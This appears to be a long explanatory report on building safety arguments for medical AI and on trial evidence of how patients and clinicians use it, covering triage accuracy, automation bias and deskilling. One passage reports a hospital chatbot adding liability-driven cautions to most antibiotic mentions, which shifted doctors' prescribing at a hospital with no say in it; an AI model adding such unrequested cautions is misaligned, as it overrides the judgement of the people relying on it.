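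Patients may have altered their pumps, in which case the design documents no longer describe the devices they are wearing. The confidence argument includes two answers to this doubt. The first is that patients are generally considered responsible and there are no reports of tampering. The second is that the pump's own checks would very probably detect any tampering and raise an alarm. The second is much stronger, provided that somebody has tested the checks. The lack of reports means little because patients at home have no particular reason to tell the manufacturer what they have done.

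Another doubt is whether an insulin dose counts as "commanded" by the patient if an attacker sent the instruction. Some pumps receive commands over Bluetooth, and the definition of "commanded" may not cover this case clearly. A definition may therefore need a challenge too, even if, as Graydon holds, it can't be true or false.

Hawkins and colleagues also warn that their argument may not be valid if somebody uses the pump "in an unplanned manner in a hospital". This reverses the move from ward to home, and it shows that trained staff do not automatically make a home device safer. An argument for home use might rely on the patient knowing what they have eaten and when they last took insulin, but a nurse starting a night shift may not know these things.

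Authors can respond to a gap by redesigning the system, restricting its use, strengthening the safety argument or collecting more evidence for the confidence argument. If the app's developer isn't sure that users can measure their own blood pressure, it might restrict the app to people who have shown a nurse that they can. But this changes the context, so the reviewer has to reread every claim made in that context.

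Under either approach, somebody has to show that the hazard list is complete. Graydon puts that claim in the main argument, where every reader will see it, while Hawkins and colleagues leave it to the confidence argument. They accept that a large safety argument may contain too many assertions to cover, and suggest prioritizing those that matter most for reducing risk. An author could follow this advice and still leave the description of the users unexamined. That description is among the parts most likely to be wrong after a system moves to a new setting, so Graydon's approach seems safer for that description. The confidence argument suits more routine problems, such as citing an old version of a document, and Graydon keeps it for evidence and steps of reasoning.

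### What the standards say now

The current GSN standard, from 2021, does not settle whether context only identifies something or also makes a claim about it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club writes that contexts "define or constrain the scope" of a claim, which fits identification, but writes in the next sentence that a contextual statement "makes an assertion", which sounds more like a claim. The Club still tells authors not to use context as evidence, and to record a statement such as "System X has no common-mode failures" as an assumption.

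The 2021 edition did adopt confidence arguments, and it uses the insulin pump to illustrate them. It improves on the original by marking trustworthiness on the document itself and appropriateness on the link between the document and the claim. This distinction is useful for the urgent-care system. The ward's hazard log may be excellent, and it remains just as accurate about the ward when the system moves into people's homes, but its link to the new claim fails.

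The same edition lets a reviewer draw a doubt on the diagram as a dashed arrow pointing at any element or link. If the doubt succeeds, the reviewer puts a cross through its target. The author can then challenge the doubt and, if that works, remove the cross. For example, a reviewer of the app could challenge the context "adults at home with a care partner" with a survey showing that many users live alone.

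Under the club's review procedure, reviewers deal with missing context before they criticize the argument. They first make sure they understand the argument, then check its structure for loops and loose ends. Next they ask whether the author has explained enough, and if not, they can demand more context before continuing. They then attack the reasoning and audit the evidence. This order saves effort because an argument can look weak when it is only unclear.

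Software for writing safety cases adds another complication. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that sets software standards, publishes the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a common format that lets different tools exchange arguments. Converting a GSN diagram into SACM forces somebody to decide what a context element is, and they have decided differently:

- SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM*, from the same club as the GSN standard, converts context in two ways. A plain statement becomes an "axiomatic" claim, one that needs no support, and a reference to a document stays a reference. "Trained nurses on this ward" could therefore become a claim if the author typed it into the diagram, and a reference if the author linked to a staffing document. The club's conversion script also leaves out the "axiomatic" label for context, although it includes it for justifications.
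- OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, a draft for SACM version 2.4, turns all GSN context into artefacts, such as documents, and turns assumptions and justifications into claims. The research institute fortiss makes a similar choice in its formal description of GSN, where context and evidence are both references to artefacts.
- OMG's *Argument Context*, another part of the draft, takes over Graydon's definition and credits him by name. Its example is an insulin pump whose "routine" use means use that complies with the user guide.

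If OMG adopts Graydon's definition, a tool could automatically replace each term with its definition and show the reviewer the result. OMG had not done so by June 2026, when *SACM 2.4 RTF*, its list of issues for the new version, still showed all 59 issues as open, including the one about context.

GSN's main rival, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), has a symbol for notes about context and other supporting information, and OMG describes these notes as outside the logical argument. Assurance 2.0, a stricter method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built on CAE, requires authors to look for defeaters, record how they resolved them, and support each step of reasoning with a "side-claim" that states when the step holds. In the ward argument, the step from "somebody checks each rating" to "somebody catches missed emergencies" might need the side-claim that the person checking is not the patient.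 At home the patient does the checking, so the side-claim is false and a reviewer can see that the step fails. The result is close to Graydon's, because a condition that has to be true appears as a claim.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, including Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that most tools automate the structure of an argument but cannot fully assess whether its meaning is coherent and correct. Language models have improved a great deal since then and may well be able to detect when a claim about nurses contradicts a definition of the users as patients. But somebody still has to find out whether the real users resemble those in the definition.

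### Does any of this make systems safer?

The evidence that safety cases work is weak, and there is even less evidence on explicit context. No published experiment seems to have tested whether stating the context explicitly helps reviewers find mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues report clearer and shorter safety arguments, but only from what they call preliminary experience. Graydon's reviewers are hypothetical, and he acknowledges that there are very few published examples to check his definition against.

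A simple experiment could test whether stating the context helps reviewers. Researchers could write an argument for a home app, include a few claims that hold only on a ward, and give it to two groups of reviewers, only one of which gets a definition of "routine use". They could then count how many of those claims each group found. Until somebody does this, the case for stating the context rests on logic alone. That logic is a strong reason to give reviewers the information, but it doesn't show that they need GSN, black squares or a definitions-only rule.

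Critics have a more basic objection, that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful results generously. She would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe. Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod accident found a similar problem. The people preparing the aircraft's safety case widely assumed that it was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became largely paperwork.

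A biased author can also skew the argument by choosing a convenient context. A developer who can't show that an app is safe for people over 80 could define its users as adults under 80 and say no more about it. Stating the context doesn't prevent this, but it lets an outsider see who is missing and ask whether the app will really turn them away.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts that current practice suffers from confirmation bias, paperwork exercises and safety cases written after the fact. In his method, writers focus on risk and look for ways the system may not be safe. He also argues that a better process will improve safety cases more than new notations and tools will, which is notable because he was lead author of the 2011 proposal for a new argument structure. His point about process applies to context too. If a team writes its safety case after it has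 finished the app, even a perfect definition of "routine use" comes too late to influence the design.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club also recommends reviews throughout a project, and suggests that internal reviewers imagine they are responsible for accepting the system. This may help, although those reviewers still work for the developer.

More notation does not easily answer the criticism that safety arguments are paperwork. Hawkins and colleagues cite the Nimrod review and blame part of the problem on single, rambling arguments to which writers add material "just in case". Moving some of that material into a confidence argument shortens the main argument, but somebody still has to write and read both. Their pump example includes a claim that the word processor did not corrupt the design document. A reviewer with one day to review the home app would probably learn more by watching a few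 patients put on the cuff than by reading such claims.

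## How well do patients and clinicians do with the same kind of AI?

Developers often test a medical AI by giving it written cases and marking its answers. A safety argument also needs evidence of how well people do when they use the AI, because a nurse or patient has to describe the problem to it and then act on the reply. Several trials from 2025 and 2026 measured this for patients or clinicians.

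### Patients and other lay users

The best-known trial of lay users is a University of Oxford study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (preprint 2025; *Nature Medicine* 2026). It tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The models identified the condition about 95% of the time when given written cases directly, but only about 35% of the time when members of the public described the cases to them. In *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to users passing on incomplete or distorted information.

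The Oxford researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. According to Nature Asia (2026), users often left out details or got them wrong, but the models also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, cite the trial as evidence that people also misapply correct advice.

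The participants were describing written cases, not their own illnesses. A person who is actually ill knows things that a written case may leave out, such as whether the pain is getting worse, but may also be frightened or confused. The models are also old, since the preprint appeared in 2025.

Breda and colleagues at Google tested a possible remedy, letting the model lead the interview. Between June 2025 and April 2026, they randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five chatbots, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025. One let the user steer the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before they finished, and their accuracy, measured by whether the right diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five, was on average about 28% higher. Accuracy did not clearly differ between questions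 from standard medical history-taking (78%) and questions the model chose itself (72%).

The chatbots' lists of diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. However, the clinicians couldn't examine the patients or ask their own questions, which is much of a clinician's job.

Only 1,228 of the participants reported a clinician's diagnosis that the researchers could compare with the chatbot's. The accuracy figures therefore exclude people who never saw a clinician, the users who most concern a home app's developer. Some participants already had their diagnosis when they opened the chat, which may have affected how they described their symptoms. The trial measured whether the chatbot identified the illness, but a user with the right diagnosis can still wait too long to get help.

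*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested AI on a less risky task. It offered 5,960 American adults on the Google Health app either a plain chatbot or one of two structured assistants that helped them prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations rated all three similarly high on safety, and found the structured assistants more thorough and better suited to each patient. Users of the structured assistants also reported feeling prepared more often, but they answered the survey right after the chat, before they could know how useful the preparation was.

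Chatbot advice given to patients before an appointment may also influence the doctor's decisions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran a month-long experiment of more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before they saw the doctor, and 17% of those patients used it. The chatbot attached a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction. Patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription (from 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to have a test (from 23%).

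Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the short term, but can't tell whether the changes were good for patients overall. Patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, although their doctors found them easier to talk to. Chen and colleagues think the chatbot's caution comes largely from developers wanting to avoid legal liability. If so, a choice developers made to protect themselves changed treatment in a hospital that had no say in it. A hospital that lists only its own software in its safety argument would miss this influence.

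### How well do chatbots judge urgency?

For someone at home, deciding how soon to get help usually matters more than naming the illness. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 41% of Americans who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it two days later, when it ran on a small model, gpt-5-mini. They wrote 60 vignettes (short descriptions of a patient) and presented each in 16 versions that changed details such as the patient's race or a friend's reassurance. The chatbot had to advise the patient to stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

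In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which is the source of the widely reported figure that it under-triages 52% of emergencies. In 65% of responses to non-urgent cases, it rated the urgency too high, mostly by one level.

The 52% figure comes from only four vignettes, which covered an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the chatbot missed none of 128 emergencies. If the two tests were combined, the rate would be 17%, so the percentage depends heavily on which emergencies the tester picks.

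The chatbot recognised dramatic emergencies but underrated those in which a patient who was likely to get worse could still talk normally. People are probably more likely to ask an app about the second kind.

Adding test results and vital signs to a vignette raised the chatbot's overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, partly because it overrated mild illness much less often. The added data didn't clearly help with the emergencies. Such data is usually available in a hospital but not at home, so the same chatbot would tend to raise more false alarms at home even if the patients were identical.

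Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked a safety banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. It appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette described only symptoms, and in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results. OpenAI could hardly cite this version of the banner as a control in a safety argument, because nobody could predict when it would appear.

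Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that this test resembles an exam more than a conversation, because the chatbot had to pick a letter and could not ask questions. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six models current in early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on different questions, all about breathing problems. Two of the three, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are newer than those six.

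| Test | Model | Serious cases rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues: four emergency vignettes in 16 versions | ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | 52% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues: the same four, original exam format | Six models of early 2026 | 17% |
| The same four in a patient's words, free answer | The same six | 50% |
| The same four in a patient's words, one-letter answer | The same six | 21% |
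| High-risk questions about breathing problems, 50 responses per model | ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% |
| The same questions | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% |
| The same questions | Grok 4.1 | 22% |

The 50% for free answers is less alarming than it looks, because every one of those low ratings was for advice to see a doctor soon. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. This advice had to be scored as one of four levels, and was often scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of free answers depended on something the patient still had to find out, and 37% included a question for the patient.

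These are sensible answers for a nurse, who can take the reading and act on it. For someone alone at home, they are safe only if the person reads the whole answer, owns a working meter and follows the advice. The Oxford trial gives little reason to assume all three. Neither a one-letter answer nor a single free answer shows what patients would do next, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test with scripted follow-up answers the most important experiment still missing. *CARE-Bench* similarly notes that testing a single moment in a conversation can't show whether a chatbot changes its advice as the patient reveals more.

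The two teams also disagree about the asthma case. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay treating such a patient, and three physicians had agreed closely on the correct answers. The clinician who audited the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought that care within a day or two was acceptable when the vignette gave only symptoms. Agreement among three physicians is stronger evidence than one clinician's opinion, though all three also wrote the test. The right answer may also depend on whether the patient can get to a doctor that day, which the four-level scale doesn't account for.

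Some chatbots avoid missing emergencies by overrating the urgency of other cases. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each recognised all 28 psychiatric emergencies. But they gave the right urgency level to only 42% to 46% of all cases, and on average rated cases as too urgent. A developer who reported only missed emergencies could claim a perfect score, but that score would leave out the false alarms a health service would have to answer.

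### Clinicians

The largest studies of clinicians come from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who works without a doctor in the room. Penda's system, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow (minor concern) or red (critical concern) signal. The officer doesn't have to ask it anything and can ignore its suggestions.

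Across 39,849 visits in the first study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025; summarised in OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health*, 2025). AI Consult used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI makes the model and was a partner in the study, so it had an interest in the result.

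Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that clinicians at first ignored more than 35% of critical warnings, and Penda's managers had to coach them to achieve those gains. The median visit took about 16 minutes with the AI and 13 without it. Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes.

A stricter trial followed between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult 2.0, which used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

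Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and after adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI. The uncertainty range is from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't show that the AI helped. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives the adjusted figure, describing it as a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant. Readers could easily miss that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI.

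Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers conclude that the AI was safe, but say the trial was too small to rule out rare serious harm. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, so it offers little evidence about the invented ward system's main job of spotting urgent illness.

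The officers' notes did improve. Reviewers checked 2,000 visits, and the odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the AI. But AI Consult let officers copy its suggestions into the notes, so some of the improvement may be only in the notes and not in the care patients received. The results for antibiotic choice, high blood pressure and child malnutrition reflect that care more closely, and they showed no clear difference.

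Clinicians also fail to use good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% of the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. In 72% of cases, the panel thought the officer's response to the advice was not clinically justified. (Accepting wrong advice is a separate danger.)

Trials with written cases show a similar loss. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnoses. Those with GPT-4, a model from 2023, had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little from using GPT-4. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted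 their first impression.

The gains were larger in other tasks. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a trial in which GPT-4 raised the scores of physicians deciding how to manage a patient by 6.5 percentage points, though they took about two minutes longer per case. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of the advice greatly affected how well physicians did on radiology cases. A standard answer produced a gain of 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses a gain of 2.5, both small enough to be due to chance.

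AI can help medical students as well as experts. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which language models improved the students' reasoning. Students may have more to gain than specialists because they know less, but unlike many patients, they probably know enough to give a model the relevant facts and understand its answer.

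### Can anyone compare the two groups?

None of these trials gave the same model and the same cases to both patients and clinicians, so any comparison rests on separate studies with different tasks, models and scoring. The Oxford trial measured the share of cases in which somebody identified the condition, while Goh's trial scored diagnostic reasoning. The 60-percentage-point gap between lay users and the models in the Oxford trial therefore can't be compared directly with the 16-point gap between physicians and the model in Goh's trial.

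*Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026) showed the same chatbot answers to ten lay people and five physicians, but asked them to rate the answers instead of making decisions. The lay people rated all the models favourably and barely distinguished between them. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. Fifteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, but if the pattern holds, a developer who tunes a home app for user satisfaction could make its advice worse.

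The two groups also used AI in different ways. AI Consult checked the work of a trained officer who had already examined the patient, and who still provided ordinary care if they ignored it. In the Fitbit trial, the chatbot worked only from what users typed, and those who ignored it had only their own judgement to rely on. Even if both groups used AI equally badly, the consequences would probably be worse at home. This difference matters more to a safety argument than any gap in test scores, and it doesn't depend on which model the researchers used.

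### Will better models close the gap?

Most of these models are out of date. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, Goh's physicians used GPT-4, and the newest models in the urgency tests date from the first half of 2026. Models have become much more capable since then, and newer ones probably no longer make some of the errors in these studies.

Improving the models' medical knowledge alone would do little for the lay users in the Oxford trial, though. Given the full written case, the models already identified about 95% of the conditions, while users working with them identified about 35%. If that ratio stayed the same, a perfect model would raise the users' result by only about two percentage points. OpenAI made a related point about Penda's clinicians in 2025, when it wrote of a model from August 2024 that "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor."

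The evidence from newer models is mixed. ChatGPT-5.5 did fairly well on the breathing questions, with 8% of high-risk responses rated too low, but nobody has shown that it would do as well on the vignettes that ChatGPT Health got wrong. In the psychiatric test, GPT-5.4 was hardly more accurate overall (43%) than the much older GPT-4o (42%).

A better model could still help by noticing when a user's description leaves out something important, asking about it, and checking that the user has understood its answer. In the Fitbit trial, changing the instructions to an old model was enough to improve the interview. Instructions may also help models judge urgency. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told GPT-5.3 Instant to reason like a frontline clinician, its accuracy on the vignettes in patients' words rose from 74% to 90%, although they ran that test only once. Repeating the Oxford trial with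 a current model that asks questions would help test whether better models can close the gap.

Part of the gap comes from the setting rather than the model. WEMU describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until AI Consult flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She listened with a stethoscope, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. At home, an app could have given the same warning only if a parent had counted the baby's heartbeats and typed in the number, and the parent would then have needed to find a clinician to listen to his heart.

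## Can the hospital argument count on staff to catch the AI's errors?

When the clinical officer in Nairobi listened to the baby's heart, she confirmed a correct warning, but a hospital's safety argument usually also needs staff to notice when the AI is wrong. The invented ward example assumed that staff catch 80% of the emergencies the system rates "not urgent", and that assumption was the only reason a seriously ill person was safer on the ward than at home. An audit showing that a nurse opened every rating wouldn't support that figure, because the nurse may have agreed with a wrong one.

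To catch a wrong rating, a nurse needs time to check it, information that did not come from the AI, and the skill to recognise the mistake. The nurse must also be willing to disagree with the system and able to act before the patient comes to harm. If each of these five conditions holds in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones hold, the nurse catches 59% of the errors (0.9⁵). To catch 80%, each condition would have to hold in about 96% of those cases.

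### Time and information

In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary-care doctors to check 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained significant errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one doctor addressed all four. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, only five doctors noticed that one draft mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the flawed drafts unedited, and 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

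All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the simulation doesn't show how often they would have made the same mistakes without them. Ward nurses may do better than the doctors because they can see the patient. But if the nurses caught only a third of the system's misses, both the system and the nurses would miss 6.7% of seriously ill ward patients, not far below the 8% missed at home.

Hospitals often adopt these tools to save time, and checking uses up some of the time saved. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, and notes that reviewing and editing may offset the gain. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. A hospital therefore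 can't assume careful checking in its safety case if it has budgeted for the full time saving.

Even with enough time, staff may not look in the right place. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 10 experienced NHS mammogram readers as they interpreted 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% alone but only 39% with the AI, even though the images were the same. In these cases, readers also looked at slightly fewer points per second with the AI (0.44 against 0.47).

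A hospital that tested its readers without the AI would therefore have expected them to catch 71% of these missed cancers, almost twice as many as they caught. The evidence for this part of a safety argument has to come from staff who are using the system.

The same readers handled the AI's false alarms better. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked when they read with the AI, and 21% when they read without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advise developers to prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. They add that developers shouldn't do this by putting more marks on the images, because cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. In triage too, a missed case is more dangerous than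 a false alarm.

A ward nurse can check the AI's output against the patient, which a mammogram reader can't do. But if the nurse only rereads the blood pressure that the system has already used, the nurse will miss an error caused by a faulty cuff. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This may partly explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, as *Augmentation or erosion* suggests. A reader can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the spot, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

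Some AI failures are invisible at the bedside. *Augmentation or erosion* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before it had been independently evaluated. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had detected only 33% of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Nurses might have noticed the false alerts, but they had no way to count the sepsis cases it missed.

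### Does using AI erode the skill to check it?

Experience partly protects staff from being misled by an AI's errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The two groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that checked only their usual accuracy would have missed the difference.

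Regular use of AI may also weaken the skill that staff need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

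The Hospitalist reports that once the centres had AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to use it or not. This makes it less likely that doctors kept the AI for patients with more to find. But the study compares two periods, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

A later study found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal.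 That final rate was not clearly different from the starting rate after the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain any lost skill once they stop using AI. That would be of little help on a ward where the system runs every day, a situation closer to the Polish study. The Norwegian results also don't rule out a modest loss, since the odds of an experienced doctor finding a polyp could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher afterwards.

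Neither study tested whether doctors catch an AI's mistakes. But a nurse needs the same ability to work without AI when the system misses an emergency or the ward goes back to paper charts. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

Learning with AI doesn't have to do harm. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees taught with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those taught without it, though the study covered only six endoscopists.

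### Disagreeing and acting in time

Doctors may follow wrong advice even when they have the time and training to question it. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

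The doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The flawed recommendations contained errors in only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, and consulting the AI was optional, though about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

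Both groups had AI, however, so the trial doesn't separate the harm from bad advice from the effect of one group missing good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below baseline. Bad advice therefore seems to do harm beyond the loss of good advice.

People also follow bad advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

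Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments as their own. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot. The similarity may also mean that the doctors paid the chatbot little attention, and it doesn't show what they would have done with wrong advice.

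Frequent disagreement with the AI also doesn't show that staff are good at catching its errors. Penda's clinical officers often failed to follow red alerts that an expert panel considered sound. A count of rejections can't show whether staff reject wrong advice more often than correct advice, which is what a hospital needs them to do.

Simulations provide little evidence about whether staff can act in time, because a participant can change an answer at any point. On a real ward, the nurse may need a doctor who is busy with someone else. In some systems, nobody gets the chance to object. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* lists several ways to use AI in screening, including having fewer people read the mammograms that the AI considers low-risk. If no human reads those images, the hospital can't count on human review to catch the cancers among them.

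### What helps staff catch more errors?

Training is the most obvious remedy, but the Pakistani trial shows that a 20-hour course isn't enough to prevent the problem. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial couldn't measure whether it helped. Clinical training may matter more than training about AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that a higher level of radiology training strongly protected against automation bias, though only 20 residents took part.

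Another remedy is to show staff the basis for a rating. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. One reason, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, is that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction and may not reflect how the model reached it. An explanation such as "normal pulse and temperature" could make a wrong "not urgent" more convincing. Showing the readings themselves still helps, because a nurse can check them against the patient.

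A reliability warning has worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation, with the scores produced by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, although the true effect could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

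This is the most promising result so far, but the trial can't show which part of the display helped. The other models may also detect planted errors more reliably than natural ones, since models trained on similar data may get the same things wrong. A hospital that adopted the traffic light would need evidence that it turns red for the system's own mistakes, and would need to find out what nurses do when it is wrongly green.

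Staff could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and Chen) compared the two orders with 70 clinicians. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave a second opinion, and 75% with the usual resources alone. The trial was too small for the gap between the two orders to favour either one, and overall accuracy doesn't show who caught more of the AI's errors. Asking nurses first would still help the safety argument, because it leaves a record of what they thought before the AI could influence them.

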